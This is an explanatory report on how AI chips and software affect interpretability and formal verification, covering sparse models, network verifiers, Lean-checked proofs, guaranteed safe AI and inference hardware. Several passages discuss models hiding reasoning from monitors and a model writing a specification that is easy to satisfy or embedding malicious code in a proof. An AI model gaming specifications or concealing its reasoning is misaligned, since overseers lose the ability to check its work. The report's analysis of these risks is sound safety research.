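Mixture of Wide Experts ran at 97.7 percent of the dense model's speed on an A6000, after its developers wrote special code for it. The hardware penalty is therefore small, apart from the memory for 2.6 times as many weights. The loss in quality is a bigger drawback. The design keeps only about 15 percent of a standard mixture's improvement over a dense model, although the standard mixture also had a third more weights. A developer could instead leave the dense model alone and train a sparse autoencoder on its outputs.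 The autoencoder scored 0.489, nearly as good as Mixture of Wide Experts.

The readable outputs were somewhat useful. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 71.5 percent. Mankash and colleagues traced this prediction to a chain of four output numbers whose labels all concerned numbers or measurement. Setting these four to zero had a much larger effect than zeroing others chosen at random, so the chain was a real part of the calculation. But the probability fell only to 67 percent, which means the model could mostly do without it.

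They also describe two similar earlier designs. MoE-X encourages sparse, interpretable neurons inside each expert, and Monet makes the kind of feature-finding that sparse autoencoders do part of training.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys other designs that do not use routing. A concept bottleneck model scores a list of concepts chosen by people, then bases its answer on those scores alone. It often loses accuracy because the list leaves out information that matters. Some versions add a side channel for the missing information, but then the answer depends partly on things people can't read. A backpack language model stores several "senses" for each word and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these senses.

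Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single weight on each connection with a learned curve that people can plot. Tensor cores don't calculate curves, which may partly explain why these networks need so much computing time. But the survey also cites work in which large ones were unstable to train and less accurate than ordinary networks. It lists slower training as a drawback of readable designs, but more often it lists limits on what they can express, which a new chip wouldn't change.

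### Sparse activations on ordinary GPUs

Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer activates only eight neurons in each block for any token. Its extra neurons alone don't explain why it is so readable, since it scored 87 percent on a test where a dense model of the same width scored 67 percent.

They also trained 35 models to find out what the sparsity costs. If M is the width of a block relative to the layer's input and K is the number of active neurons, the loss roughly followed

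loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires blocks about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That is a modest increase, but very wide and sparse blocks waste neurons. At the widest setting with eight active, 23 percent of the neurons had stopped activating on almost any input. The formula also comes from very small models, which Korznikov and colleagues say can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

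Whether a larger version could be fast depends on software. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia wrote GPU programs for models with sparse activations (*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, 2026). They added a small penalty on neuron activity when training a model with 1.5 billion weights, which left an average of fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each block active.

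A block in these models has three weight matrices. The chip multiplies the first one in full to find which neurons are active, then uses only the matching parts of the other two. Older programs needed an extra pass over the results to collect the nonzero values, which used up much of the time they saved. The new program divides the results into small tiles and packs the nonzero values of each tile as soon as the tensor cores produce them.

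Training is harder because some tokens activate hundreds of neurons, far more than the average. Cetin and colleagues store the few rows with many active neurons in dense form and process them on the tensor cores, while the ordinary arithmetic units process the rest.

| Weights | Test accuracy, dense | Test accuracy, sparse | Speed gain in use | Speed gain in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | 17.0% | −1.5% |
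| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | 20.5% | 21.9% |

(The training gain at 2 billion weights is partly due to processing more text at a time, which also raised memory use by 22 percent.)

The gains are small for a method that skips more than 99 percent of the neurons. The first matrix still needs a full multiplication, so the method can remove at most two thirds of a block's work, and it doesn't speed up attention. If the blocks do 80 percent of a model's arithmetic, removing two thirds of that would make the model about twice as fast at best. The measured gain was only 20 percent, probably because fetching scattered weights is slow. Still, the sparse models ran faster than dense ones, with almost no loss of accuracy, on chips that Nvidia designed for dense arithmetic. Much of the hardware barrier to this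 kind of sparsity was therefore a lack of software.

Cetin and colleagues aimed for speed and didn't test whether their models' neurons were easier to understand. Korznikov and colleagues warn that lower activity can hide a neuron's mixed meanings instead of removing them, and they cite work suggesting that neurons in standard mixtures of experts also have mixed meanings. Running their readability test on the 2-billion-weight model would take fairly little compute. A good result would be the first sign that a language model can become faster and more readable on existing GPUs.

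## Formal verification of networks and of what they produce

Cleaner neurons make a network easier to inspect, but even close inspection can miss a rare failure that a proof would rule out. The evidence mostly suggests that GPUs have helped formal verification, even though they favour large dense networks, about which nobody can yet prove much. GPUs speed up proofs about networks, and the dense models that suit them have become good at writing proofs that ordinary processors can check.

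### Proving a property of a network

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that a network correctly puts in class c, and a small number ε. The network is robust at x₀ if it gives the answer c for every image x that satisfies

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Testing can only sample these images, because there are far too many to try. Interval bound propagation covers them all by calculating, layer by layer, a range that each neuron's value can't leave. Adding a few constants to an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

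y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 2)

score = y₁ + y₂ − 0.5

Suppose a positive score means "stop sign". The input (0, 0) scores 3.5, and we want to prove that the score stays positive when each of its two numbers changes by up to 1.

- Each input lies between −1 and 1.
- Each hidden neuron therefore lies between 0 and 4.
- The score therefore lies between −0.5 and 7.5.

The lower bound is negative, so the method can't confirm the property, even though it is true. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving a score of 2x₁ + 3.5, which is never below 1.5. The bound is too low because the method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent and so allows both to be 0, which would require x₂ to be −1 and 1 at once. The method can fail to prove a true property in this way, but it never certifies a false one.

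Verifiers have two main remedies. They can keep each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so that terms like x₂ can cancel, or they can split the problem. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, y₁ lies between 0 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 4, so the score is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same result, which completes the proof. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses both.

### Why verifiers run well on GPUs

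An interval can also be written as a midpoint m and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b then turns them into

new midpoint = W m + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. That is two dense multiplications in place of the one that the network itself needs. Splitting suits the chip too, because all the sub-problems share the same weights and the GPU can handle them as one batch. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands at a time. A SAT solver also searches through cases, but it follows pointers around memory and leaves most of a GPU idle.

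Neural network verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. In 2026, each team chose between machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors instead (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The eight highest-placed tools all used a GPU. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 tasks in the main track, while the best tool without a GPU came ninth and solved 1,551. The tools differ in many ways besides hardware, and some entered fewer benchmarks, but GPUs clearly don't put this kind of verification at a disadvantage.

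### What limits network verification

The competition's benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow one pixel to change, and others allow all 150,528 input values to change. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of the 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many weights.

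The GPT-2 result is also weaker than a full proof, because part of it rests on errors that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then multiplied by a safety factor. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases across two models and found none, which is reassuring but isn't a guarantee. By their calibration, the changes they allow reach only 3 to 7 percent of the way from one token to its nearest neighbour. The certificate therefore covers slight shifts in the numbers inside the model, but not any other sentence a user could type.

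A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six small image networks that researchers had trained to be robust. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network and allowed 1,000 seconds for each.

| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
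| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On the easiest setting, widening the network raised its accuracy but lowered the share of images with a proof, partly because twice as many attempts ran out of time. Robust training itself lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks score well above 90 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and better hardware would not recover the accuracy lost to robust training.

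The timeouts come from case splits. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero behaves in one of two ways, and if the bounds can't rule one out, the verifier may have to try both. With n undecided neurons, there can be 2ⁿ combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, every complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. A faster chip therefore helps very little in such cases, as with SAT solvers.

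Bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals instead of tighter bounds for some of the middle layers, the final bounds changed by up to about 6 in four-layer networks and by almost 800 in a six-layer network. GPU memory is a more ordinary limit, and engineering can ease it. Splitting the weights across two GPUs cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged.

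Architecture also affects how easily a network can be verified. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured the largest change to an earlier token that a verifier can tolerate, at increasing distances from that token. With plain intervals, this margin collapsed for the LSTM and the GRU but not for Mamba, in which each number in the state depends on its own previous value and not on the others. A more compute-intensive method of tracking the bounds helped the LSTM and the GRU only a little. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, it kept a tenth of the original margin on 24 percent of documents for the LSTM and on none for the GRU. These figures come from 50 documents and one training run per model, but they suggest that the simple recurrence that lets chips train Mamba in parallel also makes it easier to bound.

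### The missing specification

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier needs a precisely stated property to prove. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses networks with 300 neurons each and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's position. Engineers have written ten properties for these networks, but nobody has a comparable list for a general chatbot.

The competition's language benchmark shows how narrow a specification has to be for verification. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier proves that every point in a box around the lists for some reworded sentences gets the right label. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings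 that fall outside the box.

Language models are often not robust. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21 percent of the time. No verifier can prove robustness in those cases, and it isn't obvious that the model should be robust there, since a different word can reasonably call for a different continuation.

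Ladner and Althoff also tried to verify the sparse autoencoders used to read a model's internal features. They worked on one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder cut the largest error that the verifier had to allow for by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the autoencoder's 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. An auditor could use the method to judge how far to trust a feature's label, but the results so far don't justify much trust.

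### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but chips round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 when a chip works from left to right, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. If the chip subtracts first, it gets 1. A GPU splits each long sum among many threads, and the split can vary with the chip, the software and the batch size.

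In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can bound the exact network correctly and still be wrong about the deployed one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that the discrepancies between the two are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs, and that the usual file formats for networks omit the details a verifier would need to account for them.

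In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026, they gave full credit for a refutation only if the counterexample worked exactly in one fixed software environment. Ladner and Kaulen's group admits that the results in borderline cases still depend on that environment.

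A verifier could allow for every possible rounding and order of addition, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation. A developer can instead make the order predictable. GPU programs may split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can get a different answer depending on how many other requests the service is handling. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, introduced "batch-invariant" programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size.

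These programs were slow at first. *LLM-42* (2026) measured one at 194 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication, 63 percent below the 527 trillion of Nvidia's standard program. When one request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and throughput fell by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that the fast standard programs always receive inputs of the same shapes. This raised throughput by 15 to 324 percent over the slower batch-invariant method, so some penalty probably remains relative to standard inference.

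Most of this barrier looks accidental, because developers wrote GPU software for speed and are now finding ways to make it repeatable. Repeatability fixes the sequence of roundings, but someone still has to prove the property for that exact sequence. *TAO* (2025) lets people check a network's computation without needing identical results. It accepts answers within an error limit for each operation and traces any dispute to a single operation. This can show that a provider ran the right network, but not that the network is safe.

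### Checking a proof that a model wrote

A separate program can also check a model's output, leaving the model itself unverified. The model can then be as large, dense and opaque as the chips allow, because nobody has to trust it. For example, in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or models write a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

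Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers equals zero. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier (KIberblick, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026).

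- The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had vetted it. Alpöge couldn't adjust it to suit his proof.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

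Sutherland's (2026) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists the checks he ran, none of which needed an AI chip. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. The fastest checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half hours of thread time, and needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which many servers have. Another checker took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Checking a proof resembles the symbolic work that GPUs do badly, but it takes so little computation compared with finding the proof that the poor fit hardly matters.

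Formal checking can take much more computation than this. A week earlier, Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a project that had used Lean to confirm the hypothesis only up to a height of 100 million. Building its 240 million lines took over 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer. Building a library differs from checking a finished proof, so the two times aren't directly comparable. Still, a better argument clearly saved much more computation than a better chip could have.

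KIberblick pointed out that nobody yet understood the proof when the communities certified it. The result was fully verified but barely interpretable. Within days, a version of about 76,000 lines followed, which gives mathematicians a more realistic chance of understanding it.

People still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the wording clause by clause. Alpöge's release also proved the hypothesis for a related family of functions, using statements that weren't in Mathlib beforehand. In two of those statements, a single strict inequality excludes zeros that would make the claim false and therefore impossible to prove. A statement that is too weak is a more dangerous mistake than a false one, because a checker will accept a proof of it.

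### Software that comes with a proof

The same arrangement works for programs. A specification defines what the program must do for every possible input, and the checker confirms that the program does it. According to Lean's website, engineers at Amazon Web Services verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, by writing a model of it in Lean, proving security properties of the model, and then testing whether the production code gives the same answers. The proof covers only the model, so they rely on ordinary testing to check that the production code matches it. Proofs about networks leave a similar gap between the exact network and the deployed one.

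AI now writes some of these proofs. In Tau Ceti, a library built on Mathlib, people set the direction, AI contributors write and review the material, and Lean's kernel checks it. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel. But in the 2026 programme plan *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace.

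Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP, is "vibe-coded", meaning that its developers had AI write the code. It solved 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. That is an impressive result for AI-written software, but nobody has proved the tool correct. When such a tool reports that a property fails, it supplies an input that anyone can try, but others mostly have to trust it when it reports that a property holds. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for those answers too, which would make it matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

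### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this arrangement from mathematics and code to actions in the world. Their proposed system, called "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model gives a mathematical description of what an action would do. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the proposed action meets the specification, and the action goes ahead only if the proof holds.

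Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. The world model describes how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand, and the specification might cap the probability of a blackout. The AI proposes a controller together with a certificate, for example a quantity like energy that falls at every step until the grid settles. Such a certificate can be very hard to find but much easier to check, so a large model can search for it on GPUs while the trusted part stays small, as with the Riemann proof.

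The world model is the weakest part of the proposal. Engineers know the equations for a power grid fairly well, but even there a proof covers only the grid as they have described it. Nobody has equations for how people respond to persuasion or for everything a new molecule does in a body, and no one can prove that a world model includes everything important. A system restricted to areas with good world models would be safer than today's general AI systems but would do much less, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

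Scale is also a problem. VNN-COMP has a benchmark on neural safety certificates, which must hold across a system's whole range of states, not just near one example. Its nine control tasks have two to six state variables, while a national grid has thousands. Splitting each of six variables into 100 steps gives a trillion combinations, and each further variable multiplies that by 100. Good certificates avoid such enumeration, but the benchmark tasks are still far smaller than a national grid.

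The best-known programme built on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its 2024 plan aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper that provides such guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because frontier models had improved so fast that he expected many of the abilities he had meant to fund to arrive anyway.

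Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This goal is much narrower than a gatekeeper for all powerful AI, but people can write a specification for it.

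Hardware played little part in this retreat. If anything, general-purpose dense models made the specialised systems unnecessary. Ammann does identify one mismatch in computing, in that today's proof tools were designed for people and often check steps one at a time. Under her programme, checkers would run in parallel, close to the model that writes the proofs. The Riemann checks suggest that this is mostly a software problem, since Lean's standard kernel uses a single thread while the fastest checker spread the same proof across 64 threads.

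### Behaviour outside the specification

A valid proof is valid whatever the aims of the system that wrote it, and Lean's kernel would have accepted the mathematics of the Riemann proof whether or not the source contained malicious code. To guard against such code, the Lean community ran its checks on an inert export, a file that can't execute anything.

The same applies to verified programs. If the specification describes only the result, a sorting program can be proven to return every list in the right order and still send a copy of the list to someone else. Engineers can add a rule against that only if they think of it. A model that writes both the program and the specification could also write a specification that is easy to satisfy.

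Dalrymple argues that a proof kernel gives feedback that is much harder for a model to game than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not just those in a test suite. That should make proofs a good training signal for honest work on formal problems. It is much less clear how far the habit of honest work would carry over to giving advice, running a company's accounts or choosing which research to pursue, where there is seldom a specification to check against.

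## Inference chips now on the roadmap

Most of the chips discussed so far can both train models and run them for users. Running them is called inference, and it has become a large enough business for companies to design chips for it alone. Some of these chips specialise in generating text quickly for one user. Inference chips make some computations cheaper to run, so they could change which models companies build. The makers have published the specifications, but most of the effects on safety have to be inferred, because many of the chips reached customers only in the second half of 2026 or haven't reached them yet.

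### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are already available, so the chip can multiply each weight matrix by thousands of them together, as in training, and its arithmetic rate limits the speed. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, where memory bandwidth limits the speed. Peake explains that for each new token the chip must read all the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores the attention layers' intermediate results for every earlier token.

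A model with 31 billion 8-bit weights takes up 31 gigabytes. One Rubin GPU reads 19.2 terabytes a second, so it can read all the weights about 620 times a second and generate at most 620 tokens a second for a single user. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer takes at least 16 seconds. Processing a prompt of the same length takes about 0.16 seconds, ignoring the computation for attention, even at the chip's 16-bit speed.

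Companies narrow this gap by serving many users in one batch. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. But every user has a separate KV cache, so in long conversations the chip uses its bandwidth to read caches instead of weights. Larger batches also make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* describes the trade-off between speed for one user and total output per GPU, which largely determines the price of a token.

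### Google and OpenAI's new chips

In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training (the TPU 8t) and inference (the TPU 8i). Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google had foreseen the demand for inference several years earlier. Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory to hold the KV caches of reasoning models.

According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), the 8i also has a new circuit that combines results from different cores, partly to speed up "chain-of-thought" processing. The circuit replaces four SparseCores, units for irregular memory lookups, which the training chip still has. Google also rewired the network between chips, so a message in a group of 1,024 chips now needs at most 7 hops instead of 16. This helps mixtures of experts, where a token may have to go to any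 chip.

OpenAI unveiled its own inference chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It developed the chip with Broadcom and used AI in the design work. The design was ready for manufacture in nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), while Hooker's figure for a new chip was two to three years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a finished design still has to be manufactured and tested. If AI keeps shortening the design work, chips for unusual methods should get cheaper too, although Jalapeño itself is for conventional language models.

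The last column of the table applies the roofline rule to 4-bit weights.

| Chip | Main memory, gigabytes | Bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4-bit operations, trillions a second | Inputs needed for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t (training) | 216 | 6.5 | 12,600 | about 483 |
| Rubin | 288 | 19.2 | 35,000 | about 456 |
| TPU 8i (inference) | 288 | 8.6 | 10,100 | about 294 |
| Jalapeño (inference) | 216 | 15.4 | 13,400 | about 218 |

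The inference chips need smaller batches, but still hundreds of inputs at once. They make the existing kind of model cheaper to serve but do little for methods that reuse data poorly. Jalapeño was running in OpenAI's labs in August. Google had promised both TPUs by the end of the year, but in mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed them as "Coming soon", along with two later variants.

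### Keeping the weights on the chip

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX departs further from the GPU. Instead of separate main memory, each chip has about 500 megabytes of fast memory beside its arithmetic circuits, so a model's weights have to be spread over many chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia obtained the chip in a $20 billion deal with the start-up Groq in December 2025, dropped a planned chip of its own, and had the LPX in production by August 2026. The architecture comes from a paper Groq published in 2020, before there was much of a market for chatbots.

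An LPX rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes and reads 40 petabytes a second. NVIDIA gives 20.7 terabytes and 1.6 petabytes a second for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, so the LPX rack has 25 times the bandwidth and less than 1 percent of the capacity. The LPX rack does 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. By the roofline rule, it needs to process only about 4 inputs at a time to reach full speed.

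With so few inputs, the chips exchange many small messages, and setting up each transfer can take longer than sending the data. The LPX avoids most of this delay because its compiler schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't have to coordinate each transfer as it happens.

In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Nvidia's rack generated 3,431 tokens a second running the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model with 100,000 tokens of context. The next-fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favours Nvidia because the firm sent Nvidia's rack one request at a time, while the other services were also handling other customers' requests.

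At that speed a token takes about 290 microseconds, but the rack could read all the weights in one or two microseconds, so memory bandwidth is no longer the main limit. The layers still have to run in order, and a message between chips takes 350 nanoseconds. If each pass produces one token, 290 microseconds is enough time for about 830 such messages in a row. More bandwidth won't remove the delay between chips, which is partly set by physical limits.

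The LPX's weakness is capacity. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, which would fill 2,800 of these chips, or 11 racks. Nvidia therefore pairs the LPX with Rubin, and NVIDIA describes three ways to divide the work:

- The GPUs read the prompt and the LPX writes the answer.
- The GPUs handle attention, including the large KV cache, and the LPX runs the blocks of neurons.
- The LPX runs a small model that drafts tokens, and the GPUs run the large model that checks them.

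Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips also keep weights in on-chip memory, released a faster version in 2026. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its new three-wafer system generates text for each user up to 30 times as fast as GPUs do. In *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), the investment firm Activant Capital reports that a 10,000-token request to the model Kimi K2.6 took 163.7 seconds on the model's official service and 5.6 seconds on Cerebras.

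### Longer reasoning, written or hidden

The gain in speed is well documented. At the LPX's measured rate, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take about 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Given the trade-off SemiAnalysis describes, it is less clear that the tokens cost less. NVIDIA says that LPX and Rubin together deliver up to 35 times as much output per megawatt as its GB200 system when each user gets 400 tokens a second from a trillion-weight model, but at that speed the GB200 has to run small, inefficient batches.

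If chips can produce long answers quickly, companies have less reason to train models to shorten their written reasoning. That would help keep the reasoning readable, but this prediction is based on the chips' speeds, and nobody has yet shown that developers respond this way.

The LPX speeds up hidden and written reasoning steps by about the same factor, so it gives developers no new reason to prefer hidden ones. Its speed could make hidden reasoning fast enough to be practical. A model could run through all its layers 32 times before each token and still write about 107 tokens a second, as fast as many services do today. In the time those 32 passes take, however, it could write 32 tokens instead.

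Training is the bigger obstacle to hidden recurrence. Most of the Full-bandwidth Transformer's extra computation comes in pretraining, which a chip that only runs models doesn't help with. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem, and Google also offers the 8i for that work. But training such a model exactly still requires replaying each attempt token by token. Inference chips probably encourage hidden recurrence a little, but much less than a fast serial chip for training would.

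A person would need around a quarter of an hour to read what the LPX generates in 1.5 seconds, so another model has to do most of the monitoring. That model reads the finished reasoning as a prompt, processing all the tokens in parallel, which is what GPUs do best. Monitoring should keep up fairly easily, as long as the system waits for the monitor's result before acting.

### Etched's bet on transformers

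In 2022 the start-up Etched began work on Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Etched explained the decision in *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, which cites the hardware lottery as a reason for confidence. The company argued that the models that run fastest and cheapest win, that transformers already had the best software, and that specialised chips would mark "the point of no return". It conceded that its chips would be "useless" if another architecture replaced the transformer.

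The technical case rested on how little of a GPU does matrix multiplication. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, each with 512 multiply-and-add circuits of about 10,000 transistors. That makes 2.7 billion transistors, or a little over 3 percent of the chip's 80 billion. By removing most of the circuits that make a GPU programmable, Etched expected to fit in far more arithmetic and to keep over 90 percent of it busy, compared with about 30 percent on a GPU. (A transformer chip also needs memory and wiring, so the other 97 percent isn't all available.)

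Etched put the cost of a chip project at $50–100 million. If a company spends $10 billion running a model, a chip that improves efficiency by 1 percent would pay for itself. This is a good argument for specialised chips but not for permanent lock-in, because a new architecture that saved a few percent could also pay for its own chip.

Etched has since widened its plans. In a June 2026 press release, the company said its systems were running Mamba as well as transformers such as Llama, and could support "models of all shapes" (Etched, 2026). Its other announcement that day, *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), attributes the expected efficiency to low-voltage circuits and memory shared between chips. Hamid (2026), whose firm Kleiner Perkins is backing Etched, writes in *Etched* that the company's thesis had expanded from transformers to inference in general, and that its first customer, the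 trading firm Jane Street, received a rack in July. Etched had signed contracts worth over $1 billion by June but, as eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* notes, had released no independent benchmarks.

The best-known chip designed around the transformer had become less specific to it by the time the first rack shipped. That was about four years after the decision to build it, and large models with recurrent layers had appeared in the meantime. A four-year lead time makes it risky to build a chip around one architecture, which gives some protection against lock-in.

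Even strict lock-in to transformers wouldn't guarantee readable reasoning. A looped model can reason without writing out its steps, and because it repeats ordinary transformer layers, a transformer-only chip could probably run it with small software changes. Lock-in would do more to keep the weights opaque, since designs that may be easier to interpret, such as those with sparse connections or learned curves, wouldn't benefit from the chip's dense arithmetic. Both effects are inferred.

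### Hedging a large GPU investment

Companies can also lock in an architecture by spending heavily on the chips that suit it. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern asks what would happen to a company with $50 billion of GPUs, and as much again in supporting equipment, if the best way to train models changed.

AI methods might shift towards search, where models learn from the results of exploring many possible answers. Search splits easily into independent parts, so the GPUs would stay useful, but the company might have paid 20 percent too much to put them all in one place.

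Training could instead become much more serial. Gwern suggests several possible causes, including a better training procedure that is hard to split across machines, a return to recurrent networks that can't train in parallel, and very small batches of carefully chosen examples. Training might then use at most a few dozen or a hundred GPUs effectively, and adding more would slow it down. If a training step took 1 millisecond on a Cerebras chip and 50 on a GPU, a model that took half a year to train on the Cerebras chip would take 25 years on the GPU.

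Gwern puts the probability of such a shift below 25 percent, but thinks that is high enough for a company spending over $100 billion to put at least $100 million into a hedge. He recommends buying options to purchase future Cerebras chips on agreed terms, and perhaps some chips for research. If the shift never happened, the company would lose about a thousandth of its investment.

When Gwern wrote, investors valued Cerebras at about $4 billion. Its market value peaked at about $56 billion after it went public in May 2026, according to Activant Capital, so the options are probably no longer cheap. But some companies now have access to fast serial hardware for other reasons. OpenAI uses Cerebras to serve models, and Nvidia has bought Groq's technology. Gwern had ruled out Groq because its chips can't train models.

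This kind of hedge weakens lock-in, which may not be good for safety. Recurrent networks without a parallel training mode have an opaque serial depth that grows with the length of the text, and the present stock of GPUs gives companies a strong reason to avoid them. The other serial methods on Gwern's list change how a model learns and needn't make the finished model any deeper. So a shift to serial methods would threaten readable reasoning only if it changed the model's architecture.

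### Weights fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes its first test chip, HC1, which runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When a reporter tried the online demo in February 2026, it answered typical questions at 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026). When the reporter asked for a 100-page book, the demo produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds.

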